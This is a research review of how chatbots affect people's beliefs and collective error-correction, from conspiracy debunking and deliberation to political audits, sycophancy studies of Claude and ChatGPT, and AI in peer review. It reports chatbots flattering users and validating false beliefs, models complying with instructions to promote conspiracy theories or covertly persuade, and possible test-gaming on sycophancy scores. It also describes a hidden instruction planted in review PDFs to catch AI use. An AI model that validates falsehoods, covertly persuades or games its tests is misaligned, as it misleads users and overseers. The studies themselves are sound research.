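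An AI can draw on decades of rebuttals to the claim that the moon landing was faked, but it has far less to draw on for conspiracy theories about an attack that happened days ago. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments just after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and just after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants discussed conspiracy theories about these events with an AI. In both experiments, the conversations reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts. When almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for more.

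The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, a second gunman was found near Trump. Among people who had argued with the AI, the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would be hidden were about half those in the control groups. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a church attack that followed, though participants scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later.

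Reducing a belief corrects an error only if the belief was false. We can safely assume that most famous conspiracy theories are false, but we can less safely assume this of suspicions about an event still under investigation. An AI instructed to reduce suspicion might also reduce justified suspicion. A harder test would include both true and false theories and check whether people move towards the truth in both cases.

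### A mediator that drafts the group's statement

The other 2024 paper dealt with groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, built a mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain used it to discuss questions such as immigration and the minimum wage:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
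2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election, and the group reads the winning draft.
5. Each member writes a criticism of it.
6. The system drafts revised statements that respond to the criticisms, holds another election, and gives the group the winner to judge.

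More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after using the system. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so it is unclear how the AI would compare with professional mediators.

Parts of this procedure protect dissent. Members write their opinions before reading anyone else's, so an information cascade like the one in Zollman's marble game can't start in the first round. Members also criticize the statements in a separate step, and Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements incorporated minority objections without alienating the majority.

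However, the simulated election picks the draft that members are most likely to endorse, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose five people are discussing the minimum wage, and four of them wrongly believe that most people who earn it are teenagers. If one draft corrects this belief and another avoids the subject, the four will probably prefer the second, so it wins. The fifth member can object in the criticism round, and the revised statement may add that some members question who earns the minimum wage. That would record the dissent but leave the error uncorrected, because nobody has to answer the objection. Tessler has acknowledged that the system does not check facts.

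On a question of values, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, agreement may be all the group needs, but agreement doesn't show that a group has corrected a factual error. To test whether AI mediation helps with that, researchers could adapt a task devised in 1985 by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, in which each group member holds different pieces of the evidence. If only one member knew the decisive fact, researchers could check whether it appeared in the final statement and whether the others then changed their answers.

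### Conversations across party lines

People also have false beliefs about their political opponents, which can make them dismiss those opponents' objections too quickly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. Most of them talked with a chatbot that either played a typical supporter of the other party or discussed something else.

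In one study, 500 people estimated the other party's attitudes to environmentally friendly products before and after a ten-minute conversation. Democrats initially thought the average Republican opposed these products, but the average Republican moderately supported them. After the conversation, participants' estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and their warmth towards the other party had risen by 4.3 points out of 100.

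That study had no control group, but the next one did. Democrats who talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who debated cats versus dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders.

The chatbot gave a distorted picture of Republicans. Its answers averaged 3.08 on the same five-point scale, while real Republicans' averaged 3.73. It still helped because Democrats' own estimates were further off. But if millions of people learned about their opponents from this chatbot, they would replace a large error with a smaller one that they all shared, which might be harder to notice.

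Among 1,104 Democrats who had a five-minute chat, the Republican chatbot raised warmth by almost 10 points at first, but a week later the difference was about 1 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A different analysis, better suited to the many ratings near the bottom of the scale, suggests that about a fifth of the effect remained.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,983 people to a chatbot that claimed to support either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them about an issue they cared about. The comparison group talked with a chatbot that shared both their party and their opinion, as a sycophantic chatbot might.

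Compared with that group, people's animosity was 5.3 points lower after a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, and 3.1 points lower after one from their own party disagreed. In the second case, animosity was lower mainly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Positions on the issue did not shift detectably. At least a month later, nearly all the differences had gone, although people whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view.

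The effect of correcting a conspiracy theory seems to last longer than that of warming people towards their opponents. One possible reason is that a believer who has learned of a flaw in the evidence can remember it, while news and social media give partisans fresh reasons for dislike every day. Repeated conversations might have a longer-lasting effect, but neither team tested this.

### Persuasive and inaccurate

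AI might change minds with invented facts as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. With a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects. In both experiments, people rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it argued for the theory.

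When instructed to use only accurate arguments, the AI still reduced belief in a theory by 11.0 points if it argued against it, but raised belief by only 4.6 points if it argued for it. Sometimes it refused to promote the theory, or presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against it.

Accurate claims can mislead too. When ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The AI could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, much like the truthful flatterer in Chandra and colleagues' model. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would miss this.

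Newer models differed widely when told to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that favours the truth in these conversations, but making a model more capable isn't enough to ensure that it does.

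Two other results are more encouraging. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims from the first, people ended up believing the theory less than they had before either conversation. Outside an experiment, though, nobody arranges that second conversation. The researchers also asked people to write social media posts before and after talking with the newer models. The share willing to post in favour of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points when the AI argued for it. Willingness to post matters for collective error-correction because people can learn only from what others choose to share.

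A much larger study found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises three experiments, published in *Science* that December, in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed over 700 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers also checked nearly half a million of the models' claims. Arguments with many facts and much evidence persuaded people best, but the more information they contained, the less accurate they tended to be. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, a bigger gain than came from tailoring its arguments to the individual user.

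This seems to contradict the finding that the AI lost almost no persuasiveness by being accurate when it argued against conspiracy theories. The subject may explain the difference. Plenty of facts contradict a false conspiracy theory, but a model that has to argue a given side of any of 700 political issues may run out of good evidence, and training that rewards only persuasion can encourage it to invent more. Persuasiveness is therefore a poor target for anyone building an AI to correct errors. People could reach the right conclusion for false reasons and then pass those reasons on.

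### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most participants in these experiments could not choose the subject or the kind of chatbot they talked with. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more natural conditions. The researchers built a chatbot app and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks.

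The covert group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A control group had an ordinary chatbot. So did the last group, but its members also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

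The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, although the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on work, money and the economy. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's app. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

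But rarity explains only part of the small effect. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had moved them as far as the open conversation moved people, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), five times the actual figure. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effects may also have faded, since the shift was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey and 0.059 among those who had one within a week, though these people may have differed in other ways.

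The result is a reason to doubt both large hopes and large fears, because laboratory experiments ensure that the conversation happens and usually measure its effect within minutes. Whether the AI is spreading a falsehood or correcting one, its effect on a population also depends on how many people have such a conversation, how much of it concerns the subject, and how long the change lasts. A company can't expect a hidden instruction to move voters as far as an open debate does. A 20% fall in the laboratory also doesn't show that ordinary chatbot use will reduce conspiracy beliefs by a fifth. If 5% of believers had a corrective conversation in a given year and each moved by 13 points, the average strength of belief among all believers would fall by 0.65 points.

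The experiment is weaker evidence about AI validation. Velez and colleagues didn't test how eight weeks of agreement affects someone's confidence. Validation could also reach people far more often than the covert arguments did, because a sycophantic chatbot can agree with whatever the user brings up, while a chatbot that promotes a particular policy can do so only when a relevant subject comes up.

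### Whether people choose to be challenged

People can usually close a chatbot that challenges them, but there is little direct evidence about how many would. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people preferred validating chatbots to disagreeable ones. However, none of the experiments described here let people choose freely between an agreeable and a challenging chatbot over weeks of normal use.

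Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how much people wanted to avoid a conversation with the other side. They offered 608 partisans a choice between discussing immigration for three minutes and reflecting on their own death, and varied the length of the reflection until the two seemed equally unpleasant. Participants knew they would have to do whatever they chose in the last round. Three minutes with a human opponent was as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death. An AI opponent roughly halved that to 5.1 minutes, but people still found the conversation worse than thinking about death for the same amount of time.

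Talking with an AI opponent may make people more willing to talk with a real one. In another of the team's studies, 67% of people who had just talked with an AI opponent chose to talk with a real member of the other party rather than spend three minutes reflecting on death, compared with 61% of people who had talked with a chatbot about cats and dogs.

People reacted less favourably when they were challenged. Kim and colleagues found that conversations that broke partisan expectations scored at least as well on objective measures of discussion quality, but people found them less satisfying. Compared with the control group, Velez and colleagues' covert group thought the chatbot was slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they sent about as many messages.

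Training could reinforce this reluctance. Velez and colleagues generated covert and openly persuasive replies to the same opening messages and scored them with a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training a chatbot on such scores would tend to make it less openly argumentative, even if nobody intended it to challenge people less.

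But people can be corrected without wanting an argument. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes a British experiment in which people researched political topics with a chatbot or an internet search, and both groups improved their knowledge about equally. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question, or asks for a fact-check on social media, has already accepted that the answer may contradict them. Institutions can also require a challenge that individuals would avoid. For example, an editor can ask authors to answer an AI's objections before publication.

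## Audits and usage records of deployed chatbots

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided how the chatbot would behave. To see how chatbots behave under their ordinary settings, researchers can audit them, which means testing them with simulated users, or study records of real people's conversations. Audits make comparisons easy but involve no real people, while records rarely show what users went on to believe.

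### Two political audits

In March 2026, two audits of how chatbots discuss politics reached apparently opposite conclusions.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had the AI model DeepSeek-V3.2 play American voters in conversations with ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot, Grok. Each simulated voter had one of five political personas, from far left to far right, and spoke in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The voters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. The researchers told them to win the chatbot over, and to end the conversation with one codeword if they thought they had succeeded and another if they thought they never would. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards endorsing the simulated voter's initial view.

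The other audit is Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. It found that all the chatbots tested nudged people away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok's replies leaned to the centre-right, while GPT's, Gemini's and DeepSeek's leaned to the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, claims that are over-represented among people who post on social media.

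According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had each chatbot discuss them several times with simulated users. Half the users had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans, and the chatbots had no information about the politics of the rest. The moderating effect remained, on average, when the chatbots had information about which side a user was on.

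### How both audits can be right

The two audits scored different things. Suppose political positions run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and a chatbot gives a user at −9 an answer at −4 and a user at +9 an answer at +4. Bisbee and colleagues would call this pandering because each user hears support for their own side, but Burn-Murdoch would count both answers as moderating because they are less extreme than the users' own positions.

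Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's final position. In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch explains that this estimate was a weighted average of the user's first position (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%). In the example, the users would end up at −8 and +8, so the gap between them would shrink from 18 points to 16. If the chatbot had answered both users at zero, the gap would have shrunk to 14.4. Under this method, two such users can move apart only if the chatbot's replies are more extreme than their own views. Replies that agreed with each user would leave the gap unchanged, whereas in Rathje and colleagues' experiments validation made people more extreme and more certain.

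Rosen-Birch also objects that the 20% weight has no good basis. Burn-Murdoch justified it with the *Science* study of almost 77,000 people that LSE summarised, but the chatbots in that study had instructions to persuade. The figure is probably much too high for ordinary use. Velez and colleagues found that people's views on an economic policy hardly changed after eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against them. The audit is therefore better evidence about what chatbots say than about how much they change people's views.

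The headline figure of 60–90% from Bisbee and colleagues needs similar care, because it includes some warranted agreement as well as sycophancy. The simulated voter judged whether the chatbot had come to agree with it, and many of the views the voter defended were reasonable. On vaccines, one liberal persona believed that medical professionals should determine safety, while a conservative one believed that individuals have a right to question official medical claims. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself.

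Other differences between the audits explain less. Revealing the user's politics can't be the main reason for the conflicting results, since Burn-Murdoch found moderation even when the chatbots knew the user's politics. Conversation length doesn't seem to matter much either. Bisbee and colleagues measured how similar the chatbot's messages were to the voter's, and each extra turn raised the similarity score by only 0.0016, when typical scores were between 0.7 and 0.8. A user's determination to win may matter more, because a chatbot that is only asked for its view is under less pressure to concede than one facing a user who keeps arguing.

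Bisbee and colleagues expect their estimates to be upper bounds, because their simulated voters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. A more basic limitation of both audits is that they simulated users and so did not observe anybody changing their mind. Bisbee and colleagues told their voters to defend a fixed position, and Burn-Murdoch calculated his users' final positions.

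### Facts, sources and vocabulary

The better evidence of pandering comes from questions that Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT after each conversation, with the same wording for every persona. One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly denied this in more than 85% of its answers to centrist and liberal personas, but in only about 60–70% of its answers to the far-right persona. Many of the softer answers were still accurate. In these, ChatGPT typically acknowledged people's "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence.

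The chatbots barely adapted their answers about vaccines to the user. ChatGPT told practically every persona that vaccines do not do more harm than good, and Grok said so in over 90% of its answers to most of them. ChatGPT's explanation of global warming also did not depend on the user's politics. These results fit Burn-Murdoch's finding about conspiracy theories. Both audits suggest that chatbots adapt little to the user when the scientific consensus is strong and the question is direct, and adapt more when a vague answer is easy to defend.

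Both chatbots also recommended more conservative news outlets to conservatives and more liberal ones to liberals. Grok gave 98% of its recommendations of the left-wing writer Naomi Klein to the most left-wing persona, and ChatGPT gave 66% of its George Orwell recommendations to the far-right persona. This could affect error-correction more than a soft answer does, since readers who only get recommendations that match their views are less likely to come across the best objections later. However, people already choose newspapers and books that match their views without AI, and the audit did not compare the recommendations with what these voters would have picked for themselves.

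To see whether real users get similar treatment, Bisbee and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of people's ChatGPT conversations on a free website. They compiled 60 pairs of politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's and the chatbot's language from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). In 7,674 political conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. The association rose to 0.42 when they compared different conversations by the same user. But shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared opinions, because someone who answers a question about "voter fraud" will naturally use the phrase, even to deny that much of it occurs.

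Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil also found that language models tend to reflect a user's political views once they have information about those views, according to La Banca (2026).

### Whether users' ideas are narrowing

Qiu and colleagues also used WildChat to test whether the feedback loop in their lock-in model is already narrowing what people think about. If it is, users' messages should become less varied, and the decline should speed up after each new version of the chatbot, because that version has learned from more recent human writing.

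The data covered about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year in 2023 and 2024. After removing messages that seemed to come from automated programs, the team used an AI model to extract some 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. To measure the diversity of a set of messages, they considered random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch containing both. If |T| is the size of the whole tree and |B| the size of that branch, diversity is

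1 − log(average of |T| / |B|) / log |T|.

The result is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. For example, if every pair of concepts in a set shared a branch holding 1% of a tree of 5 million concepts, the set would score about 0.70. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included concepts of every kind, diversity fell in both groups.

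They then looked at the three dates when the website switched to a new model version. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three. Other measures mostly agreed, although one showed an upward bend at the last switch. The team also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for individual differences and the passage of time. All six diversity measures were lower after version changes, but only two of the differences were statistically significant, and the difference on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

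Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say that they don't know why the declines occurred. There are only three dates, and anything else that changed around the same time could have affected the trend. A new version may also be good at different tasks and so attract different requests. People may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, though the team doubts that this explains the contrast in moral and political topics. The increase among GPT-3.5 users might mean that people were finding more uses for the model.

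Another limitation is that the team measured the diversity of concepts people write about, while the lock-in model concerns what people believe. If a thousand users who had discussed many subjects all began arguing about abortion, this diversity would fall even if they disagreed more than ever. It could also stay high while users held the same mistaken view on each subject they discussed.

Qiu and colleagues describe WildChat as free of self-selection, but Bisbee and colleagues point out that its users sought out an unrestricted interface, often to test the model's limits. Bisbee's team found only three users who explicitly called themselves conservative. A stronger test would randomly vary the chatbot people use. Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers could do this with their own products, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

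### What happens in conversations with Claude

The largest study of harmful validation in real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones in which Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgments for the user, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

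The table gives approximate rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user |
| Moral judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
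| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

These rates describe the potential for harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, they found signs that a user had acted against their own values. Both of these figures are probably underestimates, because people don't always return to tell a chatbot what happened.

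The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Coding made up about 40% of Claude's use, so a chatbot that people used mainly for personal advice might have a much higher overall rate.

When Claude distorted reality, it most often validated what the user already believed, and it seldom invented facts. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. The distortion usually grew during the conversation as users asked for confirmation and then built on it. This pattern, observed in ordinary use, resembles the spiral in Chandra and colleagues' model. Users rarely checked the claims against anything outside the conversation.

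Among conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion also got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who later regretted sending a message that Claude had written gave lower ratings, but those who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average. A feedback button is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of error, because the people it harms most don't know that anything is wrong.

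A further test was more reassuring about whether training on approval will make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, then used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. This selection did not change the share of distorting replies much. The preference model was trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' preference for validation.

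The rates are uncertain. The AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Moderate distortions of reality were about five times as common as severe ones, so if the AI had mislabelled 5% of moderate cases as severe, more than a quarter of the reported severe cases would be mistakes.

The rate per conversation also doesn't measure how many people are affected. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one severe distortion of reality. But a small group of vulnerable people who use Claude heavily may account for most of the cases. The researchers couldn't check this because they could not link conversations by the same user.

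The study is also limited as evidence about the effect on society because its category "none" combines conversations in which Claude corrected a misunderstanding with those in which there was nothing to correct. If Claude removed false beliefs in 10 of every 1,000 conversations and reinforced them in 1, its users would be better informed overall, but the published rates would be the same as if it had removed none.

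Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over that period, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards more personal conversations can't explain the whole increase. The rise began around the release of the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, which a change of model alone would not explain.

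The trend may reflect people growing more willing to confide in Claude, or a change in who clicks the rating button. As models improved, for example, fewer users would have had failed coding tasks to complain about, so emotional conversations would make up more of the ratings even if they were no more common. The trend is a reason to repeat the measurement on a random sample each year, but it is not good evidence that Claude became more harmful.

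### Whether a second chatbot would catch the mistake

Somebody who doubts a chatbot's answer may well ask another chatbot. How much this helps depends on whether the two make correlated errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

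Suppose two chatbots each get 20% of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on a wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓). But suppose they tend to find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong 12% of the time, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They would then agree on a wrong answer 7.2% of the time, and someone who treated their agreement as confirmation would be misled more than five times as often. A second chatbot would still help, because the two would disagree on many of the questions that one of them got wrong, but it would help less than a source whose mistakes were unrelated.

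Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied the answers of more than 70 models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers described time as a river or a weaver. Similar metaphors do little harm, but the same lack of variety could narrow the explanations that a scientist considers or the policies that a council discusses.

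ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when the question described it as already in force, but only about 34% when the question presented the same trade-off as a new proposal. The chatbots showed no clear bias of this kind in advice about recipes or home heating. Some caution about change is sensible, since people know more about how an existing policy works. But a society corrects a bad policy by changing it, and advisers that share a preference for existing policies would make that harder, whichever party introduced the policy.

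Models can give similar answers and still pander in the way Bisbee and colleagues found. ChatGPT and Grok could both give a conservative much the same answer, and both give a liberal a different one. Each user would then find that the second chatbot confirmed the first. This would make views more uniform within political camps and more divided between them.

### What developers measure

Developers also test for sycophancy and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an early example, reported that the average sycophancy score on conversations resembling real use fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard version of GPT-5. In early measurements of actual use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used such scores as a reward in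 training, so the first result may partly reflect the model learning to do well on the test. The figures from actual use are more convincing, but outsiders couldn't check them.

Anthropic likewise said in its summary of the Claude study that sycophancy had declined from one generation of its models to the next. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models and found no significant trend since 2024. The two studies used different measures, and a chatbot can stop praising bad ideas while still giving more arguments for the user's side than against it.

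Sycophancy can also fall on a fixed test while becoming more common in actual use. Suppose a developer halves the rate of sycophantic answers about relationships from 10% to 5%, while conversations about relationships grow from 2% to 6% of all use. Sycophantic relationship advice would then rise from 0.2% to 0.3% of all conversations, even though the model had improved. To separate changes in the model from changes in how people use it, a developer would have to publish both results on an unchanged set of questions and rates from a random sample of real conversations.

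Outside researchers can rarely produce the second figure. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions that their published analyses address, and that public collections of chats over-represent casual use. In spring 2026, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies on Claude's usage data through a privacy-protecting tool, and it hopes to expand the programme.

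## Peer review: what AI reviewers have changed

Peer review is better documented than most forms of collective error-correction. In machine learning, conferences review and publish full papers, as journals do in other fields. Several of these conferences also publish their referees' reports and scores, so researchers can compare reviews written before and after ChatGPT's release. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who know AI well and adopted it early, and peer review in other disciplines may not change in the same way.

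### What human referees missed

Referees overlooked serious errors long before AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. Decisions also depended heavily on chance. In 2021 another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, had separate committees judge the same papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) notes that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers.

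Referees rarely raised the same points, either. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a 1990 study in which two reviewers of a paper usually had no criticism in common. Disagreement about the verdict is a nuisance for an editor, but varied criticisms are useful because a second referee who repeats the first adds little.

### More papers, and more AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Submissions to AAAI, a general AI conference, doubled in one year to more than 30,000. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI's organisers needed over 28,000 people to judge them.

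Submissions have also grown outside conferences. On arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before review, monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October the site limited each submitter to two papers a month, explaining in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that its moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Much of the growth may therefore come from people who submit only one or two papers a month, or from co-authors who take turns submitting.

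Many referees have coped by using AI themselves. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) analysed the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Of about 75,800 reviews, 15,899 appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and more than half showed some AI involvement. ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, but warned that having it write a whole review might break the code of ethics.

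Other venues are stricter. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, May 2026) checked the rules at 111 leading venues and found that 58% of the medical journals banned reviewers from using AI, compared with 21% of the AI conferences.

### How detection works

One way to detect AI text is to measure how often each word appears in known human writing and in known AI writing, then work out which mixture of the two best fits a given review. Another is to train a classifier on many examples of both. Pangram, the company behind the 21% estimate, uses a classifier that sorts text into five levels, from fully human to fully AI-generated.

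Reviews written before ChatGPT are a good test for false alarms. Pangram ran its classifier on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully generated. Pangram sells the detector and chose the test, but false alarms would have to be thousands of times as common to explain a figure of 21%.

Human reviews that an AI has polished are harder to classify. Gusev used a different detector, MELD, which flagged all of 5,000 AI-generated reviews and at most 0.4% of the older human reviews from any one source. It also flagged 39.5% of human reviews whose language an AI had polished. A flag from such a detector is therefore good evidence that AI affected the wording, but it doesn't show whether a person or a machine found the problems the review raises.

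A detector's results also depend on its settings. NeurIPS (2026) used Pangram's software to screen submissions to its track for opinion pieces, where it allowed AI only for copy-editing. The software splits a text into stretches and flags each one it classifies as probably AI-written. It flagged every stretch in 28.2% of the papers when the stretches were 250–350 words long, but in only 2.2% when they were about 100 words long. Shorter stretches locate AI text more precisely but miss more of it. With the shorter stretches, the software flagged an average of 91% of the text in ten test papers written by ChatGPT. The organisers rejected 178 papers outright, relying in the less clear cases on further evidence such as the authors' declarations.

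Some ICML reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. To check, the organisers hid an instruction in each PDF these reviewers received, telling any AI that read the file to include two particular phrases in its answer. They drew the phrases at random from about 170,000, so the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. The check flagged around 1.5% of the reviews, and the organisers rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule.

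But the trap missed most of the offenders. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram's classifier, which labeled only about half of those for papers under the ban as purely human. Conferences can prove a few violations almost beyond doubt and estimate the total reasonably well, but they can't identify most of the reviewers responsible.

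### Kinder scores for weak papers

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) applied the word-counting method to over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A text counted as AI-assisted if the method attributed more than 15% of it to AI. The table gives the average scores, out of ten, at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
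| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. Using AI in reviewing therefore seemed to give AI-assisted papers an advantage of 0.38 points.

These averages compare different papers, though, and the AI-assisted papers that got AI-assisted reviews may simply have been better than the others. Sharma and colleagues therefore took 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind and subtracted each paper's average human score from its average AI-assisted score. A paper's topic and quality affect both scores, so their effects largely cancel out. On average, AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than human reviews did, and human-written papers 0.24 points higher. The apparent bonus for AI-assisted papers shrank to about 0.10 points, which could plausibly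 be due to chance.

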